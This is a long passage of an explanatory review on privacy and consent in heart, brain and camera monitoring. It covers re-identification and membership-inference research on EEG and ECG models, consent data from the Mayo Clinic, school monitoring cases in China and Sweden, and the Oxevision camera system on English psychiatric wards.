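Only one of these studies used a learning program. In *Privacy Preservation and Identity Tracing Prevention in AI-Driven Eye Tracking*, Rehman, Dæhlen and colleagues (2025) recorded only nine students playing an educational game. A program identified the student behind 99.7% of the records when the training and test data were random samples from the same gameplay. Its accuracy fell to 63% when it was trained on the easier levels and tested on the hardest one. The lower figure is more relevant, since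 an attacker would rarely have half of the recording they wanted to identify.

The evidence for heart signals and movement is harder to assess. Pergolizzi and colleagues write that less than five minutes of heart, breathing or gait data can be enough to identify a person, with success rates of up to 86%, but they do not give the group sizes or the time between recordings. Rehman and colleagues cite a study by Na and colleagues that re-identified 85.6% of adults and 69.8% of children in a physical activity survey after protected identifiers had been removed. The sample of about 4,700 adults and 2,400 children was large for this field, but the study matched people on demographic details as well as movement.

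### Small groups are easier to search

Checking whether a recording came from one named person is much easier than working out which of thousands of people it came from. Suppose a program has a false match rate of 0.1% and compares an unnamed recording with stored recordings from 10,000 people. It will wrongly match about ten of them (10,000 × 0.001). Even if it also finds the right person, that name is one of about eleven on the list. The table shows the same program searching groups of different sizes, assuming its errors are independent.

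| Stored people | Wrong matches expected | Chance of no wrong match |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (a class) | 0.03 | 97% |
| 200 (several wards) | 0.2 | 82% |
| 1,000 (a school) | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 (a large archive) | 10 | Below 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 (a city) | 1,000 | Practically none |

EEG programs can't yet keep false matches to 0.1% without missing many genuine ones. Fallahi and colleagues found that their program rejected too many of the right people at the strict thresholds biometric standards require. At the newer model's equal error rate of 5.5%, a search of 10,000 people would return about 550 wrong names, and a search of a class of 30 would return one or two wrong names. Nobody is therefore likely to identify a stranger in a national archive from a few seconds of EEG alone.

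But an attacker rarely has only the EEG. Safe Harbor allows sex and age to stay in the record, and these might cut 10,000 candidates to about 60, assuming half are the right sex and their ages are spread evenly over about 80 years. At a false match rate of 0.1%, a search of 60 people would produce a wrong match about one time in 16. Diagnosis and state of residence would narrow the group further.

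Longer recordings also make identification easier, up to a point. Fallahi and colleagues noticed that samples from one session tend to be either all close to a person's enrolled sample or all far from it, perhaps because the cap sat differently that day or the person was tired. Ten hours from a single day when the samples are far from the enrolled one may therefore be less useful to an attacker than a minute from each of ten days. Continuous monitoring over a school term or a long illness provides recordings from many days.

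### Identity inside general-purpose models

A model's output can identify people even if the model was not designed to recognise them. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) describes an EEG model trained for another task. Using only that model's output, a simple program could tell which of 15 people a recording came from 48% of the time across sessions, compared with 7% for guessing. Lin and colleagues tested LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE on four datasets. In all 12 combinations, differences between people accounted for 13 to 89 times as much of the variation in the models' output as they would in random numbers. Fine-tuning the models to detect a condition increased this share further.

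Having the same people in the training and test data inflates a diagnostic model's accuracy, as it does with classroom scores. An earlier evaluation with this overlap reported 90% accuracy on a chronic stress dataset. When Lin and colleagues put different people in the two sets, accuracy on the same dataset fell to between 43% and 50%, no better than guessing.

A company that deletes EEG recordings but keeps their embeddings can't claim to hold anonymous data, although deleting the raw signal makes some attacks harder. In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai (2026) tested how well embeddings from three EEG foundation models hide identity. Among 20 people, a simple comparison linked 95% of BIOT's embeddings to the right person, 76% of LaBraM's and 47% of EEGPT's. The enrolled and test samples came from the same recording, which made the task easier than linking recordings from separate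 days. On sleep EEGs from 13 people, only 20% of LaBraM's embeddings were linked to the right person, where chance would give 8%.

### Membership inference and memorisation

In a membership inference attack, the attacker gives a trained model a person's recording and looks for signs that the recording was in its training data. For example, a model trained to fill in hidden pieces of signal may do so more accurately for recordings it was trained on. The attacker learns only whether the recording was in the training data, but if all that data came from an epilepsy clinic, the recording's inclusion suggests that the person has epilepsy.

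Memorisation means a model retains enough of a training example to reproduce it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats memorisation and membership inference as closely related, and notes that language models and image generators have reproduced training examples when researchers prompted them repeatedly. An EEG model has no obvious equivalent of a text prompt. Hanley and colleagues suggest that an attacker might supply the start of a person's recording and see whether the model completes it, but regard both the risk and the method as unknown.

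Hanley and colleagues cite successful membership inference attacks on smaller brain models, such as EEG classifiers in brain-computer interfaces and neuroimaging models. In one attack, Gupta and colleagues (2021) targeted models that estimate a person's age from a brain scan. They could tell whether a given scan had been in the training data between 60% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the model and the attacker's level of access.

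Hanley and colleagues also wrote that nobody had demonstrated membership inference on a brain foundation model. Two later papers come close. In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) trained foundation-style models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They set each attack to wrongly flag at most about 1% of non-members as members. For two datasets of 15 people each, an attacker with access to the embeddings of certain models identified every member in the test. For a dataset of 139 people, the same method identified 6% to 28% of members, depending on the model.

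The perfect scores are less alarming than they look. The non-members came from other datasets, which used different equipment, so the attack may have detected the equipment rather than the person, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Each test also had too few people to measure a 1% false alarm rate reliably. For members, the tests used the same recordings that had trained the model, so the results don't show whether the attack would work with a new recording of the same person.

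Tai tested membership inference on brain foundation models, but only for the training data of a small classifier added on top. The attack's AUROC ranged from 0.50 (chance) to 0.70. Tai did not reconstruct any EEG recordings and makes no claim about membership in the pretraining data. Hanley and colleagues' statement therefore still appears to hold for pretraining data as of December 2026, and nobody has shown that a brain foundation model reproduces its training recordings.

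That is weak reassurance, because few people have tried. The attacks on heart data generally did worst on the largest dataset, which suggests that the risk is greatest for models trained on small datasets. A patient whose EEG is one of 15,000 in an archive is probably harder to detect than a pupil in a single school class whose data a vendor used to fine-tune a model.

### The need for a named recording

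All these attacks require a second recording of the person. Muhaimin and Nagarajan gave their programs a named session from every person, and Tai stresses that an attacker can't name anyone who is missing from the reference set. Membership inference also requires a recording of the person. Someone who downloads the Temple archive but has no other recordings to compare it with may be able to group recordings from the same patient, but can't identify the patient. This requirement protected people substantially when EEGs existed only in hospitals and laboratories.

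Consumer devices produce recordings tied to a customer's account, which could be used to identify people in public archives. Hanley and colleagues imagine a headband company that compares its customers' EEGs with public clinical archives to find out which customers took part in an epilepsy study. On current evidence, the company would mostly fail. When Fallahi and colleagues enrolled people with one make of research cap and tested them with a very different one, the equal error rate was between 39% and 44%, compared with about 12.5% between two similar caps. Some of the Temple recordings are also many years old, and EEG matching becomes less accurate within a year. Matching across different devices may improve, however. Fallahi and colleagues attribute the high error rate largely to a lack of training data, as only a handful of people in their training set had worn both caps.

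Identifying people from recordings is easier in schools, because the groups are small, everyone wears the same model of headband, and the school or vendor may already hold named recordings from the previous term. If a vendor tells a class of 23 that this term's recordings are anonymous, anyone with access to last term's named recordings could probably still identify many of the students. A hospital could do the same with patients, because it keeps the named originals of whatever it releases, and so could a manufacturer whose cloud service handled the data before the names were removed.

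Matching can be even easier when two devices record a person at the same time. A patient who wears both a smartwatch and a hospital's chest patch creates two heart-rate records, one of them tied to a personal account. Over a night, the rises and falls in heart rate would probably match closely enough to link the two records without a biometric model. Removing the date from the hospital's copy, as Safe Harbor requires, would leave this pattern intact.

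## Consent by patients, pupils and parents

Removing names from a recording does not reliably hide whose it is, so it matters whether the person agreed to be recorded. Hospitals can collect signatures easily. At one American hospital, almost 96% of patients agreed to cameras and sensors in their rooms, though nobody measured how many understood what they had signed. Schools have more trouble ensuring that consent is freely given. In 2019, Sweden's data protection regulator rejected the consent a school had obtained for face recognition, even though parents had agreed and any student could decline.

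### What valid consent requires

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it. Medical ethics also requires that the person deciding understands what staff tell them and has capacity, meaning they can take in information, weigh it and communicate a choice. Continuous monitoring makes each of these conditions harder to meet.

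People cannot be fully informed before they consent to continuous monitoring, because nobody knows everything that should be disclosed. A nurse who asks to take blood can name the tests the laboratory will run, but nobody can list all the conclusions that future models will draw from months of heart or brain recordings. Fifteen years ago, nobody could have told a patient having a sleep study that a model like SleepFM would one day use such recordings to predict disease. A hospital can still name the signals it will record, the companies that will receive them and the date they will be deleted, and admit that it cannot list every possible inference.

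Patients seem to want practical facts about AI tools. Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025), in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, held written online discussions with 42 American patients. The participants asked what a tool is for, who makes it, how accurate it is, who oversees it, and whether anyone might share or sell their data.

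People may consent without understanding the information they were given. Someone who reads that a patch records heart rate and movement may agree because neither sounds private, without realising that together they can reveal a sleepless night or a panic attack. Staff can check understanding by asking patients to explain the monitoring in their own words, but a busy admissions desk may not have time.

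A patient's capacity to consent can come and go during an illness. Someone who is clear-headed at registration may be delirious two nights after surgery and unable to object, while the sensor keeps recording at a time when the data may be especially revealing. Another patient may arrive confused, then recover and find that a relative agreed to the monitoring for them. Staff should then ask the patient for consent.

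Whether a person can choose freely depends on what would happen if they refused. Patients rely on the staff who ask for their consent, and pupils rely on the teachers who mark their work, so both may worry that refusing will count against them, even if nobody threatens them. The worry is greater when the hospital can detain the patient, as on the psychiatric wards in England that use cameras.

Keeping to a specific purpose is difficult because the same recording has many uses. Snoek and colleagues point out that a wearable can measure more than people consented to, since the signals that indicate attention can also support other analyses. An institution may be tempted to choose a purpose such as "improving care and technology", which allows almost any use.

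People can withdraw consent only if they remember that they are being monitored. They soon stop noticing a wristband, and a sensor in the ceiling is even easier to forget. Weiner, Dankwa-Mullan and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical challenges and evolving strategies in the integration of artificial intelligence*, note that a model may already have learned from a patient's data by the time the patient opts out, and that engineers can't easily remove that data's influence. They also question whether asking for consent once is enough, because many models keep updating on patient data.

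### Consent at the Mayo Clinic

Detailed figures on hospital consent come from the Mayo Clinic in Jacksonville, Florida. In *Documented patient consent for ambient video monitoring technologies in an academic hospital*, Godsey, Galloway and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 9,522 consecutive patients whom staff had asked to accept "ambient monitoring" between January 2025 and February 2026. The hospital uses cameras and other sensors in the patient's room, with audio as well as video, to detect hazards, follow movement and let staff care for patients remotely. This monitoring raises much the same questions about consent as a heart trace, though it is a different kind of recording.

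Staff recorded consent from 9,125 of 9,522 people (95.8%) and a refusal from 184 (1.9%). For the remaining 213 (2.2%), staff had recorded no answer or had been unable to get one. The refusals include a very small number of people who first agreed but later changed their minds. Men and women consented at almost the same rate.

| Group | Patients | Consented | Refused | Missing or unobtainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
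| White | 7,847 | 96.1% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Black or African American | 1,017 | 94.2% | 3.7% | 2.1% |
| Asian | 245 | 98.4% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Race unknown, declined or other | 413 | 93.2% | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| Aged 18 to 44 | 1,390 | 95.0% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| Aged 45 to 64 | 2,954 | 95.8% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Aged 65 to 74 | 2,542 | 96.7% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Aged 75 and over | 2,636 | 95.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% |

After adjustment for age and gender, the odds of consent were 34% lower for Black patients than for White patients, and 44% lower for patients in the "unknown, declined or other" group. These percentages are larger than the differences in the table because, when nearly everyone consents, a small difference in consent rates produces a large difference in odds. The higher rate among Asian patients could be due to chance.

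The last two columns are more informative than the overall rates. Consent was missing about equally often for Black and White patients, but Black patients refused more than twice as often. In the "unknown, declined or other" group, missing consent accounted for most of the gap. The youngest and oldest patients consented at nearly the same rate, but the youngest refused most often, while the oldest rarely refused and were the most likely to have missing consent.

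Godsey and colleagues suggest that delirium, cognitive impairment, communication problems or having no relative to decide for them may explain why consent was missing for some older patients. They had no data on these factors and stress that old age is not the same as incapacity. They think the racial differences may reflect trust, communication and past treatment by the health system, but could not adjust for income, education or earlier experiences of care.

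Most patients first saw the consent form while registering at the hospital or its emergency department. The hospital told them in the form that taking part was optional, that refusing would not affect their care and that they could revoke consent at any time. By signing, patients let the hospital use the data for care, operations, education and technology development, including de-identified use by outside partners. Their consent also covered future admissions unless they revoked it. The hospital does not add the data to the legal medical record, so patients who request their records presumably won't find it.

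Other hospitals would do well to copy how Mayo enforces patients' decisions about consent. The electronic health record controls the monitoring equipment, which switches on only if consent is on file and switches off immediately if the patient revokes it. Patients who can't respond are therefore not recorded by default, although they also miss any benefit from the monitoring. An indicator in the room shows when monitoring is active.

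The form's broad scope is harder to defend. Someone registering with chest pain appears to make a single decision covering monitoring that night, product development by an outside company, and monitoring during a later admission that may be years away. A patient who signed at 70 before a hip operation could return at 78 with dementia and be monitored because of the old signature. Godsey and colleagues also do not say whether the hospital deletes earlier recordings when a patient revokes consent.

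They warn that documented consent does not show that patients understood the monitoring or chose it freely. Patients may have signed because the form looked routine, they were too ill to pay attention, they wanted to please the staff, or they feared for their care despite the written assurance. The small number of revocations is also weak evidence, since patients may have forgotten that their consent was still active. The warning is more credible because it comes from the hospital's own staff, including members of its Department of Ambient Intelligence. Interviewing a few hundred of these patients the next day about what they had agreed to would reveal more about their understanding than collecting another 9,000 signatures.

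### Parental permission and the child's assent

Young children generally cannot give legally valid consent, so a parent gives permission for them. Researchers also seek the child's assent, which US federal rules on human research define as affirmative agreement, so a child who merely fails to object has not assented. These rules do not usually apply when a school buys monitoring headbands for everyday teaching, although laws on children's data may still require a parent's consent.

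Parental permission protects children best when parent and child want the same thing. Parents deciding on a heart monitor for a sick child usually have the child's health in mind. With attention scores, however, the parent may be the very person the child wants to keep the data from. Snoek and colleagues describe a *Wall Street Journal* report from a monitored Chinese primary school, in which a boy who kept dozing off in class said his parents punished him for it. The child in such a case has his own privacy interest, which his parents are badly placed to waive for him.

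What counts as meaningful assent depends on age. A six-year-old can't assess a data-sharing agreement but can say that a headband is uncomfortable and that they don't want to wear it today. A 16-year-old can understand who will see the scores and can reasonably expect a refusal to be final. At either age, the school could ask before each session and accept a refusal without demanding a reason.

The school's authority makes it hard for pupils to say no. Most have to attend by law, so they can't avoid a monitored classroom. A pupil with no attention score may also look uncooperative to the teachers who give grades and write references. Some systems make it impossible to refuse completely. SetEasy's camera, for example, films the whole room, so a pupil who declines the wristband may still contribute data.

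Opting out also draws attention. If two pupils in a class of 30 don't wear their headbands, everyone can see who they are. Pupils with ADHD or epilepsy may have the most reason to refuse, but refusing invites questions about why. A hospital patient in a private room can decline without other patients seeing.

### What students think of monitoring

Snoek and colleagues talked to one class of 31 students, aged 16 and 17, at a Dutch gymnasium, an academically selective secondary school, about wristbands that would use heart rate and skin conductance to estimate the attention of the class or of individual students. When asked for a first impression, 11 students favoured using the wristbands, 19 were neutral and one was against.

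The students became more critical when the discussion turned to risks. They expected that comparing themselves with classmates would make them insecure, and that they would feel pressure to concentrate all the time. Some feared that teachers would use the data to single out and ridicule individuals. Snoek and colleagues had not found this worry in the literature, where writers tend to assume that teachers mean well. One student said of not paying attention, "it is their right". The students thought monitoring would be most useful for showing inexperienced teachers when a class had lost interest.

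The session involved one class from fairly well-off families, and two of the three researchers who led it develop wearable devices. The early enthusiasm shows curiosity about an idea more than willingness to wear a wristband every day. The class teacher suggested that only the student should get the signal and decide whether to act on it, which would give students far less reason to refuse.

University students in Australia were much more negative. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, recruited 132 of them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each student watched six videos of mock-up learning software. The first two showed the software offering help, either an on-screen hint or a visit from the teacher, and did not mention sensing. In the other four, a camera tracked either the student's gaze to detect attention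 or their face to detect emotion, and the software then offered the same two kinds of help. After each video, students rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, shortened | Sensing not mentioned | Sensing in use |
|---|---|---|
| It would make learning easier | 3.60 | 2.56 |
| I would control my own pace | 3.04 | 2.22 |
| Being observed would distract me | 2.97 | 3.90 |
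| I feel anxious about using it | 3.03 | 4.22 |
| Being observed is uncomfortable | 3.26 | 4.33 |

Han and colleagues found no significant difference between how much students minded gaze tracking and how much they minded emotion detection, although they had expected students to mind gaze tracking less. Who responded to the data mattered more. With sensing in use, average anxiety was 4.50 when the software called a teacher and 3.93 when it displayed a hint.

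The students then compared six ethical concerns in pairs and chose the more worrying one each time. Having no choice about whether and how the technology is used won about 78% of its comparisons, and having no control over private information won about 70%. The other four, which each won between 36% and 41%, were not knowing how the system evaluates students, failing to help them learn, misjudging when they need help, and treating them unfairly. The published totals contain a counting error, but it is too small to affect the top two.

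Students' written comments show what may happen when people can't refuse. One student said they would wear a mask and sunglasses to class, or stay away. Another expected that having to act attentive would itself be distracting. An autistic student expected their unusual facial expressions and eye contact to attract unnecessary attention.

The study probably overstates the effect of sensing. Everyone saw the videos without sensing before the ones with it, which made the contrast obvious, and nobody used a real system. Even so, ratings on most statements moved by about a point on a five-point scale, which is a large shift.

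The Dutch and Australian findings can be reconciled because the students considered different uses of monitoring. The Dutch students heard about a wristband that might improve lessons, whereas the Australians watched software report a student's difficulties to a teacher. Students in both studies objected to teachers receiving information about individuals. A consent form should therefore give more attention to who receives the information than to the sensor.

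### EEG headbands in a Chinese primary school, 2019

In 2019, Xiaoshun Central Primary School in Jinhua, in eastern China, had pupils wear EEG headbands made by BrainCo, a Massachusetts company. Pictures of the children spread online and caused an outcry. Sixth Tone reported that, at the end of October, local education officials ordered the school to stop using the headbands. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese parents stop school from using brain-monitoring headbands on their kids*, the trial ended at the parents' request.

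The school and the company both said they had consent. BrainCo's founder said that parents had signed an agreement (beijingkids, 2019), and school officials told reporters that pupils took part "willingly" (Vice). Some parents supported the trial, including one mother quoted in *School stops using brain monitors for students* (Ma, 2019), who thought it would help children form good study habits.

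It is much less clear what the parents had agreed to. The Irish Times' *Chinese primary school halts trial of device that monitors pupils’ brainwaves* contains conflicting accounts of who could see the data. A teacher said that it went to a company server, but a company spokesman said it stayed in the school's database. A Beijing newspaper reported that parents received some of the data, which the spokesman denied. He also said that teachers could see only averages. But the headbands lit up in different colours to show teachers and parents whether a child was focused, according to the product instructions that Ma describes.

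Parents are unlikely to have been well informed, since the people running the trial could not agree on where the data went. Parents may not have known about the commercial interest either. A former pupil with a stake in the business had donated the headbands, and BrainCo's founder said the headbands were for testing. The children were therefore helping to test a product, which calls for more careful consent than using an ordinary classroom aid does.

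A Chinese regulation that took effect on 1 October 2019, weeks before the trial ended, tightened the rules by calling for parental consent to collect, transfer or use children's online information. Parental consent was the one safeguard the school and company already claimed to have, so the rule alone would not have settled the dispute.

Hunterbrook Media's *The “Harvard” Startup That Became A “Little Dragon” in China* describes BrainCo as preparing to go public at a valuation of $1.3 billion. It also alleges that the company gathered brain data from schoolchildren and elite athletes while taking money from the Chinese government. Hunterbrook has an affiliated investment fund that can trade on its reporting, which is a reason to treat the allegations with caution.

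### Face recognition in a Swedish school, 2019

The school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, was more careful. For three weeks, a camera filmed 22 upper-secondary students as they entered a classroom, and software compared their faces with stored photographs to record attendance. The school kept the data on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked cupboard. Parents gave explicit consent, and students who declined could have their attendance taken in the usual way. The local school board estimated that the system would save the school 17,280 hours a year.

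The regulator nevertheless found the consent invalid. Datainspektionen's *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019) cites a GDPR passage saying that consent should not count where there is a clear imbalance of power, especially if a public authority is asking. Students depend on the school for grades, study grants and their education, and so for their chances of work or further study. The regulator therefore considered the relationship between student and school as well as the choice on offer. It also rejected the idea that a pilot could follow looser rules.

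The decision does not rule out all consent in schools, and Datainspektionen mentions school photographs as a case where consent might work. Attendance is different because it is compulsory and the record has consequences for the student.

The regulator fined the school board 200,000 kronor, about €20,000, and warned it against using the system in future. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection, as the regulator is now known, says this was Sweden's first fine under the GDPR. The board appealed and lost. MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021) reports that an appeal court in Stockholm agreed that the consent was not voluntary. In France, a court in Marseille ruled against face recognition at two high schools in February 2020. Biometric Update's *French high court rules against biometric facial recognition use in high schools* reports that the regional government had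 called the project "experimental" and gone ahead despite the French regulator's objections.

The Swedish reasoning rests on the school's power over students, so it would also apply to heart and brain signals, although neither case involved them. An attention score can affect what a teacher thinks of a pupil, which makes it more like an attendance record than a school photograph. University students are adults, but they depend on their institution for grades, so some of the same reasoning applies to them.

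### Proposed repairs

Tiered consent replaces one signature with separate choices for separate uses. Mayo's form, for example, could have separate questions about monitoring during this stay, monitoring during later stays and use by outside companies. This might help because patients differ in how they want to consent. In discussions run by Stroud and colleagues, some patients thought that agreeing to treatment already covered AI, while others wanted to give one broad consent, consent to particular uses, or be asked every time. Patients also worried more about third parties than about their own care team. But each extra question makes the form less likely to be read, so the hospital should treat an unanswered question as a no.

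Renewed consent means asking again as circumstances change. Han and colleagues propose prompts at key moments, such as before sensing starts on a difficult task or before a teacher sees the result. Godsey and colleagues recommend asking patients to reaffirm consent when the technology or the use of data changes, and giving them simple ways to change their minds in the room and after discharge. Asking again could help people whose capacity fluctuates or who forget the sensors are there. But a pupil asked before each of six lessons a day would answer 1,080 prompts in a 180-day school year, and would soon dismiss them without reading. It makes more sense to ask when something important changes, such as when data goes to a new recipient, the system makes a new kind of inference, or a patient is admitted again or recovers from delirium.

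If hospitals told patients about low-risk tools without asking for consent, patients would have fewer decisions to make. *Ethical Challenges and Current Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology* (Chamsi-Pasha and Chamsi-Pasha, 2025) summarises a proposal by Rose and Shapiro to sort medical AI into tools that need no notice, tools that need only notice and tools that need formal consent. A hospital would consider how independently the tool acts, how far it departs from standard practice, whether it interacts directly with patients, how much clinical risk it carries and how much administrative work consent would create. The chest patch at Houston Methodist might need only notice under these criteria, because staff check every alert and the patch poses little physical risk.

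None of the five criteria covers how revealing the recording is or who else receives it, and a medically harmless sensor can still reveal a great deal. Patients may also care about tools that experts consider routine. Stroud and colleagues found that 28 of 42 participants thought it important for their care team to tell them about every use of AI. The group was small and well educated, and volunteered through a research registry, so the proportion may not hold for patients in general. Weiner and colleagues cite a study that casts doubt on the assumption that low-risk or widely used AI needs no extra explanation. Notice alone seems reasonable for monitoring that staff use for immediate care and then delete, but not for recordings that the hospital keeps for other purposes.

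The last proposal is to offer a real alternative without sensors, so that people lose nothing by refusing. Chamsi-Pasha and Chamsi-Pasha argue that patients who refuse should not lose treatment or essential services. They also oppose incentives, such as insurers offering wearables in exchange for health data.

Hospitals can unintentionally undermine the alternative to continuous monitoring. Several units at Houston Methodist made overnight checks less frequent after introducing a sensor patch. If a ward did this for everyone, a patient who refused the patch would have neither a sensor nor the old schedule of checks. The ward has to keep the more frequent checks for patients who refuse, which reduces the staff time saved.

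Han and colleagues suggest that classroom software could use the time students spend on a task, or their answers to on-screen questions, to judge when they need help. That could give everyone an alternative to sensors without singling anyone out. But if it works about as well as a camera or headband, the school no longer has a good reason to use sensors.

### Whether consent is the right safeguard

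Some critics think that asking for consent is a mistake when the monitoring has no good justification. Asking leaves a patient, a parent or a 12-year-old to judge whether the system works and whether its maker is trustworthy, though the institution is far better equipped to investigate both. Consent also doesn't make the measurements accurate if, for example, a model can barely distinguish emotions using EEG data.

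The Skellefteå decision supports this view. Apart from the problem with consent, Datainspektionen found that face recognition was more intrusive, and used more personal data, than taking attendance required. The system would have failed that test even if every student had consented freely. Snoek and colleagues similarly ask whether teachers need attention sensors. Intensive care staff, by contrast, monitor unconscious patients who can't consent, and because the need is obvious, few people object.

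There are still good reasons to ask for consent. An institution is not a neutral judge of its own project. The Skellefteå school board was counting the hours it would save, and the donor of the Jinhua headbands had a stake in the company. Individuals may also have reasons to refuse that nobody else knows about, such as a past experience of surveillance or a condition they want to keep private. An institution can also learn about problems from refusals. The higher refusal rate among Black patients at Mayo gives the hospital a reason to investigate that it would not get from testing the equipment. The Australian students were more worried about having no choice than about any other problem on the list, so dropping consent to protect them would take away the choice they were most worried about losing.

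Consent works better as a veto than as a justification. The institution should first show that the monitoring is useful and that nothing less intrusive would do, and only then ask people to accept it. There is a reasonable case for continuous monitoring on surgical wards, since it can reduce the time patients spend with low oxygen levels, but a patient can still reasonably refuse. Attention monitoring in classrooms has not met that first requirement, and pupils' consent cannot make up for this because they are rarely free to refuse.

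## Camera monitoring of vital signs on psychiatric wards in England

Oxevision is a camera system that films psychiatric patients in their bedrooms and measures their pulse and breathing. Hospitals in England have used it since about 2017, and several switched it on without asking patients, some of whom were not legally free to leave. There is still no strong independent evidence that the cameras make patients safer, but there is much firmer evidence that hospitals mishandled consent. A public inquiry is considering whether to recommend that the NHS stop using the system.

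Williamson (2026) reports in *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* that about 40% of mental health inpatient services in NHS trusts (the public bodies that run hospitals in England) use Oxevision, including some children's wards. Stop Oxevision, a campaign led by people who have used these services, argues in *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026) that every camera should be removed.

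### How Oxevision works

The fullest public description of the equipment comes from Laura Cozens, head of patient safety at its manufacturer, LIO. She gave evidence to the Lampard Inquiry, which is examining deaths of mental health inpatients in Essex, and the inquiry's *Transcript of Hearing 13 October 2025* records her answers. The company began in 2012 as Oxehealth and announced its new name in August 2025.

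A case a little over a metre long, fixed where the wall meets the ceiling, holds a camera and two infrared lamps. Hospitals install it in bedrooms, in seclusion rooms (where staff isolate patients who may hurt others) and in suites where police bring people in crisis to be assessed, but not in bathrooms or communal areas. Staff see the results on two or three tablets per ward and on a monitor in the nurses' office, so they can check a patient without going to the room.

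To take vital signs, a staff member selects a room on the tablet. Clear live video of the room appears for 15 seconds to let them confirm that the patient is in a suitable position, and the software works out the pulse and breathing rates. It reports only pulses between 50 and 130 beats a minute and breathing rates between 8 and 39 breaths a minute. A patient whose breathing had slowed to six breaths a minute after a sedative would therefore get no reading rather than a low one. Cozens cited the sedative effect of psychiatric drugs as one reason for using the system, so staff need to know that a missing result may be an emergency.

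The system also monitors for movement and unusual activity and sends alerts, which each hospital can configure for its patients. Another part replaces the clipboard on which staff record their regular checks, which may be every 15 minutes or every hour. Cozens described the vital signs reading and a sleep module as regulated medical devices, but did not list the safety alerts, which are at the centre of the dispute about patient deaths.

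Staff see only the 15-second clip during a reading, but according to Williamson the camera films around the clock. NSUN, a network led by users of mental health services, says the company first conceded that the system makes recordings at the October 2025 hearing. The Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026) notes that one London trust may request these recordings for incident reviews or investigations. Campaigners have asked the data protection regulator how long the company keeps the video and who else can watch it.

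### Evidence on safety

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and care services in England, commissioned the consultancy SQW to review the evidence. The resulting report, *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025), draws on 68 documents and 11 interviews. SQW delivered its findings in March 2024, and the CQC published them 17 months later.

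The most striking results in the review come from one study of wards with cameras, which found relative reductions of 44% in bedroom self-harm and 48% in bedroom incidents involving ligatures. Percentages like these can come from small numbers of incidents, since a fall from nine to five is also 44%. The figures also cover only bedrooms, where the cameras are, and some patients may have harmed themselves elsewhere instead. People with experience of the technology told the reviewers that it could increase the risk of self-harm or change its form. One trust reported 26% less use of restraint in four psychiatric intensive care units, but some of the reviewers' sources considered the camera itself a form of restriction.

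Little of the research is independent. *Video-Algorithmic Patient Monitoring in Mental Health Inpatient Settings* (Gooding, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic review that found nine studies of this kind of monitoring, all from the United Kingdom. The reviewers rated eight as low quality, and the same eight declared conflicts of interest. In what appears to be the same review, requested by NHS England, the reviewers concluded that the evidence did not support using surveillance technology to improve safety or care, or to save money.

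Researchers have since done a meta-analysis, and Stop Oxevision links to a critique of it. The critique's main finding is that Oxevision had no statistically significant association with four of the five measures of patient safety. A small group of studies can easily miss a real benefit, so this doesn't prove that the cameras make no difference. But the one significant result is weak evidence of a benefit, because if the cameras had no effect and the five measures were independent, at least one would still look significant about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95^5).

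Two statisticians gave the Lampard Inquiry a similar assessment. According to Edwards's summary of their evidence in *Mental health services in Essex*, the research offers "only limited and cautious support" for Oxevision. They accepted that the technology was feasible and might help wards run, but found no strong independent evidence that it improved safety or was clinically effective.

LIO relies instead on counts of incidents. A spokesperson told Williamson that the system had flagged 935 ligature incidents and 436 self-harm events on the Essex trust's wards alone. These figures suggest that the alerts often detect real emergencies, and some probably brought help sooner. But they don't show how many incidents staff would have found anyway, how many the system missed or how many false alarms it produced. Cozens told the inquiry that the system had supported staff in 1,774 incidents, but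 that figure has the same limits.

The number of deaths under monitoring is just as hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*, citing the Guardian, reports that five patients whom the Essex trust was monitoring with Oxevision died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years. To tell whether the cameras raised or lowered the risk, we would need to know how many patients the trust monitored and how many died on similar wards without cameras.

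Individual cases reveal more about how the system can fail. Elise Sebastian died in 2021, aged 16. Her family's lawyer says that staff had muted the alerts and left her alone for nearly 30 minutes, according to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*. Sophie Alderman, who was 27 and feared being spied on, died in August 2022 while Oxevision was monitoring her. Her mother has told the inquiry that the monitoring was unsafe and contributed to her daughter's paranoia.

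These accounts come from a bereaved mother and a lawyer for families, but the failure they describe is plausible. Alerts on general wards do not always get a documented response either, and staff who trust the screen may visit the room less often. Hospital policies commonly prohibit replacing in-person visits with Oxevision. East London NHS Foundation Trust told the inquiry of an "ongoing need to guard against substitution", which suggests that a written policy is not enough.

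### The ombudsman's decision on Miss B

In 2021, a patient known as Miss B entered a ward run by the Essex trust. She found it distressing to feel constantly watched, and received contradictory information about whether the camera was recording her, according to *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?*, an article on a website for doctors. She said that staff had not asked for her consent, that there was no information on the ward about the system, and that staff refused her request to turn it off.

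The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles complaints that the NHS has not resolved, partly upheld her complaint in April 2026. Williamson reports that the ombudsman found four failures:

- The trust did not seek Miss B's consent.
- It did not give her adequate information about the technology.
- It did not turn the camera off when she asked.
- It did not keep enough records to explain how it had used the system in her care.

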